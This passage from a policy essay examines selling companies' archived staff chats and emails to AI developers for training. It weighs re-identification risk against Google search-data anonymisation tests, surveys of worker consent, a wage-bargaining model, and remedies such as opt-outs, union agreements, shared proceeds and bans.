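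These measures are useful but limited. A promise does not bind someone who steals the data, and the breach at Mercor showed that companies in this trade are targets. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. It also cautions against relying on a holder's lack of motivation to identify people, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. A secure environment protects the archive only while the data stay there, and the model trained inside it eventually goes out to customers.

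### Google's position on search data

Alan Chapell accused Google of contradicting itself over anonymisation. Whether it did depends on how similar search data are to Spirit's messages. Google has a point about search data. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a code, and journalists identified one woman from what she had searched for. The code linked all of her searches, as referential integrity links each person's messages in a staff archive.

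The European Commission has since tried to avoid this problem. In July 2026 it specified how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must anonymise search data before sharing it with other search engines. Alphabet must remove user and device identifiers and keep only the day of each search. It must also delete searches containing a name or other term that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for during a 13-month period. It can keep at most three related searches together, so that nobody receives a person's full history.

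Alphabet tested an earlier version of these rules on a week of Irish searches and reported identifying several people in under two hours. The Commission questioned how realistic the test was but tightened the rules in response. It also had reason to doubt Google's caution because, according to PPC Land, it had found that Google's first offer removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique searches, which would have left rivals with little of use.

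d'Entremont and colleagues then ran an independent test on a sample that Alphabet provided. They compiled public profiles of 98,501 people, such as conference speakers and athletes, and tried to find their searches. Google checked the suspected matches. The researchers identified 0.094 per cent of the people, or about 93, which was below the 0.47 per cent they had set in advance as an insignificant risk. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work and cost €105, so expense alone would not deter an attacker.

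The researchers' conclusion holds only if the software that removes names catches at least 88 per cent of them, and they did not test whether it does. Most of the detectors in the tutoring and informal-message tests fell short of that on at least some kinds of detail. The Commission's rules also protect only the person who typed a search, not the people named in it. A staff archive has the same weakness if the firm cleaning it concentrates on who wrote each message and overlooks the people discussed in it.

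Some differences between the two datasets support Chapell's argument, and others weaken it. Search histories can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs that people would never mention at work, and Alphabet has to share them with several competitors. Spirit's archive went to one buyer, under a court-approved agreement with an outside assessor. But Spirit's employees are easier to identify because they are a far smaller group than Google's users, and the archive keeps long chains of linked records, while the Commission allows chains of only three searches.

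Google could therefore argue consistently that both datasets need strong controls, but it could not easily argue that three linked searches are too revealing to share while years of linked emails are safe once the names are gone. The encouraging result from the search test does not show that removing names protects people in workplace messages, because it depended on cutting the links that make a staff archive worth buying. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a company's linked emails and chats. Spirit's assessor could commission one in which a team receives the cleaned archive and a list of former employees, and the result is the number of those employees the team can find.

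## The arguments over consent, and ways of giving workers a say

Even if a data-cleaning firm removed every identifying detail from an archive, the people who wrote the messages could still object that nobody asked them. It is hard to say how many would, because pollsters have mostly asked workers about monitoring by their own employer, and the studies below include no separate question about selling old messages to an AI developer.

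### What workers say they would accept

Many office workers would let their employer analyse their messages if they expected to benefit. Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying staff, asked 1,000 office workers whether they would voluntarily share work-related chat and email text so that their employer could find and fix problems in their working lives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *A surprisingly high number of workers say they’re okay with their employer* that 43 per cent answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes". Just under a third objected, and the rest said "maybe". Qualtrics has a commercial interest in such schemes. Also, an employee who would share her messages to improve her own workplace might refuse to share them with a stranger.

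Opinion on monitoring in general is more evenly divided. In a survey published by Long Island Business (2026), 54 per cent of respondents were comfortable with software that tracks activity such as keystrokes and screen time, and 46 per cent were not.

Workers agree much more about disclosure. *New Polling*, from the AFL-CIO, an American union federation that campaigns for disclosure, reports that 94 per cent of people think workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Only 7 per cent of those with jobs said their employer had told them how or when it did so. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588 people. Hardly anyone would oppose disclosure when asked, so the 7 per cent figure is more informative, although some of the rest may work for employers that don't monitor staff with AI.

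*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) came closest to the question of AI training. In early 2025 the researchers recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, and showed each worker one of two short videos about AI at work. Both videos described what AI could do, but only one explained that developers can train it on records of people doing their jobs. The researchers then asked whether an employer, having paid for the work, should have the right to its byproducts, such as recordings of how people do it. Only 14 per cent of those who saw the video without the explanation disagreed. The explanation nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from 5.8 per cent to about 11 per cent.

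It also made people less willing to share what they knew. An index of their unwillingness to do things such as record a demonstration of their skills or accept more monitoring rose by 35 per cent. The respondents were paid survey-takers saying what they would do, so the change in real offices could be larger or smaller.

The researchers then described three policies to everyone who had seen the explanation. About 70 per cent liked the idea of controlling their own work data and negotiating a price for it. Most also supported the other two, collective control and a ban on using everyday work data to develop AI. The ban would have stopped employers from selling such data to other firms, but it also covered the employer's own AI, so the answers do not show what people thought of a sale alone. Sixty-nine per cent would not take a pay cut to get a policy they liked, perhaps because they thought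 they should already have the right.

### The case for access

The owner of the billing company could start her defence of the archive sale by reminding her former staff that they were paid for their work. The engineer wrote her diagnosis of the rounding fault at work, for pay, about the company's own code. If the company had asked her to put the same knowledge in a manual, it could have sold the manual without asking her again. The chat message is less tidy than a manual, but that seems a poor reason to give her a veto.

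The staff also knew that their messages were not private. The company had told them in its policy that managers could read anything on its systems, and office workers know that a lawyer, an auditor or a new boss may one day read old threads. Anyone who wanted to keep a remark from strangers could have made it in person.

If the company has failed, blocking the sale of its messages leaves less money for its creditors, who may include a small supplier with an unpaid invoice and employees owed wages. Their losses are certain, whereas the people in the messages may never be harmed.

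The public could gain too, since an agent that has practised on real billing faults might help a small firm that cannot afford an engineer, and staff might spend less time on tedious repairs. Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates* reports that 76 per cent of workers say their preferred AI tools lack access to company data or work context. The finding directly supports retrieval, not training, but it also suggests that AI with little knowledge of office work disappoints people.

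Finally, the owner argues that selling de-identified text harms nobody. If no one can tell who wrote a message, its sale does not affect the engineer. American hospitals can share properly de-identified patient records without asking each patient, and medical research would suffer if they had to trace everyone first. A company with thousands of former staff and customers would also struggle to find them all, and its messages are usually less sensitive than medical records.

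### The case against it

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sets out a theory, contextual integrity, that explains how a message can be open to a whole office and still be wrong to sell. She argues that people have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

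In the invoice thread, the engineer mentions that a colleague is off with back trouble, to help her manager plan the repair. The manager could pass this on to whoever arranges cover for sick staff for a similar purpose. An AI developer would receive the remark for a purpose unrelated to his absence, so the sale breaks the norm even though his back trouble was never a secret. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji apply similar reasoning to Spirit's archive, which they say could reveal things employees "never expected to leave the context in which they were disclosed".

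A company could reply that norms change, and that people hired after ten years of such sales will expect them. Nissenbaum accepts that norms can change, but judges a new practice by whether it serves the purposes and values of the setting at least as well as the old one. People use office chat to get work done together. An assistant that searches the thread to help the engineer find a fault serves that purpose, but selling the thread does not, and it could make cooperation harder if people became guarded.

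Consent also means little if a worker could lose her job for refusing, and employers seldom offer a choice about data collection. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 per cent of US firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools. Of those firms, 90 per cent said workers could not opt out.

The owner's points about wages and company policy do not apply to the bookkeeper. A different company paid her, she never saw the billing company's policies, and she wrote in the channel because her invoices were wrong. Her only alternatives were to report the error by telephone or leave it uncorrected.

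Staff who fear an unknown reader may also stop discussing their pay and conditions in writing. Staff already have some reason to be careful. Frerick and colleagues cite surveys of union organisers in which the share of union elections where the employer used electronic surveillance rose from 14 to 32 per cent between 1999 and 2021. They also cite reports that Amazon considered a staff chat app that would block messages containing words such as "union" and "pay raise". Employers can monitor or block messages without selling an archive, so these examples do not show how much a sale would add to the fear. Cullen and colleagues looked for a related effect by asking people how they would behave under monitoring. Those who knew about AI training were somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

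Finally, workers may be helping to automate their own jobs without extra pay. In a survey of more than 1,000 US workers, 59 per cent expected employers to use AI mainly to cut jobs and costs, according to Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs* (2026). Cullen and colleagues built a model of how work records could lower wages even for people who keep their jobs. Once the company owns an AI trained on its workers' records, a worker's wage becomes

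w = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

where θ is the value of what she produces, α is the value of what the AI could produce without her, and γ is the share of the difference that she can win in bargaining. To take invented figures, an engineer who produces $100 of value an hour and can win half of it earns $50. If the AI could produce $60 without her, employing her adds only $40, and her half falls to $20. Workers who foresee this have a reason to hide what they know, and in the model that can leave the company worse off as well.

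The model has only one employer. When a company sells its archive to an AI developer, however, any company can buy the resulting agent, so the engineer could not escape the lower wage by changing jobs. But one small company's archive probably adds little to what agents can do, so refusing to sell it would protect her pay only if most other companies refused too.

### Replies, and the facts they depend on

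| Argument | Best reply | Fact that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer paid for the messages | A wage buys work for the business, and nobody at the company paid the outsiders | None: this is mainly a moral question about what a wage buys |
| Staff knew the messages were not private | A warning about monitoring is not a warning about sale | What the policy said, and whether staff had seen it |
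| The sale repays creditors | The people in the messages bear the risk and may receive nothing | Who receives the money |
| Real records make agents more useful | Invented companies or volunteers' records might work as well | A published test comparing the sources |
| De-identified text harms nobody | Someone may recognise the writer, and she can object to the use even if nobody does | How many former staff a hired team can identify |
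| The sale breaks the norms of the office | Offices already show messages to auditors, lawyers and buyers of the business | What people expected when they wrote |
| Staff cannot safely refuse | Former staff can, and an outside firm could keep refusals secret from managers | Whether people who refuse suffer for it |
| Outsiders never agreed | Companies have always kept letters from outsiders and used them in their business | What the customer contracts promised |
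| People will write less openly | They already know their employer can read their messages | Whether writing changes after a sale |
| Workers automate their own jobs unpaid | People have always trained successors and written manuals as part of their jobs | Whether such agents lower pay in the occupation |

Research by Cullen and colleagues weakens the argument that staff knew about the monitoring. In their sample, 70 per cent said their employer monitored communications, but fewer than half had received a formal policy on what data it might collect or how it might use them. A company that relies on having warned its staff should at least be able to show that it did so.

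The owner's comparison with a manual fits the engineer's diagnosis but is a poor fit for the rest of the thread, since no company would print the remark about the colleague's back in a manual. The wage argument is therefore a much stronger case for selling a record of the repair than for selling the conversation around it.

The claim that de-identified text is harmless depends partly on whether the firm cleaning the data can hide people's identities, which is doubtful for long, linked records. Even perfect anonymity would not satisfy an engineer who objects to training her replacement, because her objection is not about being identified.

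### What consent would require

To consent to a sale, an employee needs to know who will buy her messages and what the buyer will do with them. She must be able to refuse without losing anything she would otherwise have had. She also needs a way to withdraw her consent, which is hard to offer because developers cannot easily remove the effect of her messages from a trained model.

A seller could partly solve that problem by naming the buyer some months before the export, so that people had time to withdraw. Someone who withdrew after training could still require the developer to delete its copy of her messages, stop passing them on and keep them out of later models. The seller should tell people beforehand that withdrawing after training can achieve no more than this.

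An engineer who signed a clause covering her work messages when she was hired in 2019 could not have known which AI developer would want them in 2026, or why. She might have lost the job offer if she had crossed the clause out, and most such clauses offer no way to withdraw consent. Her signature can reasonably cover uses she could foresee, such as her manager reading a thread during a dispute with a customer, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to the sale of her messages to an AI developer.

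A later opt-out can give people much better information, because the employer can name the buyer and the use in the notice. But it treats silence as agreement, even when a former employee never opens the email and so hasn't decided anything. The process can also discourage people who do object. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, includes one from a person whom a platform had asked for screenshots proving that its AI models held their personal information. An opt-in would be fairer because silence would keep a person's messages out of the sale, though the seller would have far fewer messages to sell.

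A union can hire a lawyer, question the buyer and refuse a sale on behalf of all its members, so no individual has to stand out by objecting. Spirit's unions won exclusions and an outside assessor that no flight attendant could have obtained alone. But a majority can accept terms that some members would refuse, and the union does not represent managers or customers. Its agreement is closer to the result of a vote than to personal consent. It can still be a fairer basis for a sale than a signature at hiring, because the union has real power to refuse.

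None of these arrangements includes the bookkeeper unless the seller also writes to her. European regulators are sceptical of employees' consent for similar reasons. In Germany, a works council's approval cannot replace a legal ground for processing the data.

### When one person refuses

Four people have a stake in the invoice thread: the bookkeeper, the engineer, the manager and the colleague on sick leave. Suppose the company may sell a thread only if everyone in it agrees. If each person agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the share of four-person threads it can sell is p⁴:

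0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

If 90 per cent of people agree, the company loses about a third of these threads, and if 70 per cent agree, it loses about three-quarters. Colleagues probably influence one another, so the losses would be smaller than calculated. Even so, requiring unanimous consent would make most archives much less valuable.

The company could instead remove only messages written by the person who refuses. If the engineer refused, the buyer would lose her diagnosis, which is the most useful part of the thread, but would keep the manager's joke about the colleague. If the colleague refused, this rule would remove nothing, because he wrote none of the messages, so the company would also have to search for remarks about him. If the bookkeeper refused, the company would also have to find the copy of her complaint in ticket 4127 and any email that quoted it.

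A workable compromise would set different rules for direct messages and open technical channels. For direct messages, where people say more about themselves, the company could require everyone's agreement. For open technical channels, it could remove what an objector wrote and what others wrote about her, then check whether the remaining messages still made sense. The buyer would get some broken threads, but it could bear that loss more easily than the person who refused.

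### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention periods | Leaves fewer old messages to sell or steal | The sale of recent messages | Staff lose useful history and possible evidence |
| Notice before sale | Lets people object or seek advice in time | Gives nobody the power to stop the sale | Tracing former staff and outsiders |
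| Individual opt-out | Respects people who object | People who never see the offer | Gaps in shared threads |
| Collective agreement | Gives staff bargaining power | Outsiders and workplaces without a union | Slow negotiation, and terms that bind a dissenting minority |
| Shared proceeds | Pays the people who did the work | Privacy | Small sums that are expensive to distribute |
| Excluding private messages | Removes many of the most personal conversations | Personal remarks in open channels | Some lost context |
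| A ban | Stops lawful sales | Theft, and perhaps the employer's own AI training | Lost income and possibly less capable agents |

**Retention and exclusion.** A company that deleted all chat after 14 days, as Michigan State University's retention setting does, would have almost no archive to sell. But its engineers could not look up why someone changed the rounding code last year, and an employee whose manager had harassed her in chat might lose the proof. Keeping technical channels for years and direct messages for weeks would make more sense, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. Leaving direct messages out of a sale is easy, because an administrator can export channels without them, but this would not have protected the colleague with the bad back, whose health came up in a channel shared with a customer.

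**Notice and opt-out.** Notice is useful only if people have time to act on it. Spirit's general deadline gave them little more than a weekend. A notice should name the buyer, list the systems in the sale and explain how to object. The seller should send it to current and former staff and to outside correspondents. Opting out should not mean losing something people need. *Move Fast and Mend Things* records a complaint from someone who had to let an email provider train on all their messages to use one feature. An employee who could opt out only by giving up the company's chat would be even worse off.

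Some union contracts already contain terms that could restrict the sale of workplace messages. The *Digital Bargaining Hub*, a collection of contract language from Public Services International, a global federation of unions, includes a clause from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE). The clause forbids the employer to use or disclose employees' personal information without their express consent, except where the law requires it, and lets employees withdraw that consent at any time. The ban on disclosure would seem to cover a sale to an AI developer, but only for messages that count as personal information. In its bargaining advice, CUPE also recommends that employers give the union an annual list of the personal data they collect, and that any data contract with an outside company conform to the collective agreement.

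Unions can also negotiate ways to check that an employer keeps its promises. In a 2020 British agreement on vehicle cameras, which Public Services International also reproduces, the employer agreed to leave sound recording off and to consult before changing that. A union steward could ask to see that it was still off. A similar term for chat might let a union representative inspect the log of bulk exports. The representative could then see whether the archive had been copied, without reading anyone's messages.

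Such protection is still patchy. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 US union members for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* and found that 38 per cent knew of at least one contract term on electronic monitoring or automated management. Only 23 per cent knew of a duty to notify workers before introducing such tools, and 42 per cent did not know what their contract said on the subject. The survey did not cover terms on selling workplace records or training AI on them, which are probably rarer. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has rules on consent, notice and pay for digital copies of performers, but Allwork.Space notes that union membership is especially low in computer and financial jobs, whose records AI developers particularly want.

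**Shared proceeds.** Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* describes a marketplace where people can sell data about their phone activity. They choose what to include, set a price and can block particular buyers, which gives them far more control than employees have over a company archive. But Verb excludes text messages, and a marketplace that accepted them would have to decide how to treat the other people in each conversation. Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay people directly for their data struggled to attract users.

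Individual sales could also lower everyone's pay. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, workers' records can largely replace one another. If the engineer with the $50 wage refuses to sell hers, the company can train nearly the same $60 AI on her colleagues' records, so she has little to bargain with and her wage still falls to about $20. If the workers control the records together, a refusal leaves the company with no AI, so they can protect the $50 wage. If the AI could produce $120 an hour, a group that won half of that would get $60. This may be why individual control, the policy workers liked best in the experiment, does worse for them in the model than collective control.

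The result holds only if one person's records can replace another's. A specialist with unique knowledge could do well alone. The model also leaves out disagreements within the group, such as whether an engineer with ten years of detailed threads should receive more than a receptionist with one. Any payment to the staff of a closed company would probably be small, as it would have been at Spirit.

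Vana, a startup that Axios also describes, asks users to pool their data and decide together which companies may train on it. This resembles the collective model, but employees could not pool their work messages without their employer's permission, because the employer usually owns the copyright and controls the export. New laws could change that. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy options. The Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* suggests that lawmakers could give workers part ownership of AI systems trained exclusively on their data. Part ownership might suit a surgeon whose movements train a surgical robot, but it would be much harder to apply to an office agent trained on archives from hundreds of companies,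 because nobody could easily measure each person's contribution.

Discounts for sharing training data can also reward the wrong party. Axios reports that Meta released a coding agent that costs much less if customers let Meta train on their work. When an employer accepts, it saves the money while its engineers supply the training material.

A ban on selling workplace records, such as the one proposed in Washington state, would protect people who never heard of a sale, including the bookkeeper if it covered outsiders' messages. Staff would also not have to refuse their employer. Creditors would lose out, as would anyone who might have benefited from better agents, though nobody can estimate the latter group's loss without a published test of whether real archives are worth having.

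Developers could still learn how offices work under a ban. In the version that Cullen and colleagues described to workers, AI developers would have to hire people specifically to produce training data. For example, a developer could pay an engineer and a bookkeeper to repair a deliberately broken billing system, and record all their messages. Both would know who wanted the recording and could turn the job down, and neither would have reason to mention a real colleague's health problems. The messages might sound less natural, and each thread would cost far more than one bought in a bulk archive. Lawmakers could allow for this by banning sales by default but exempting small collections in which every participant, including people outside the company, had agreed after learning the buyer's name.
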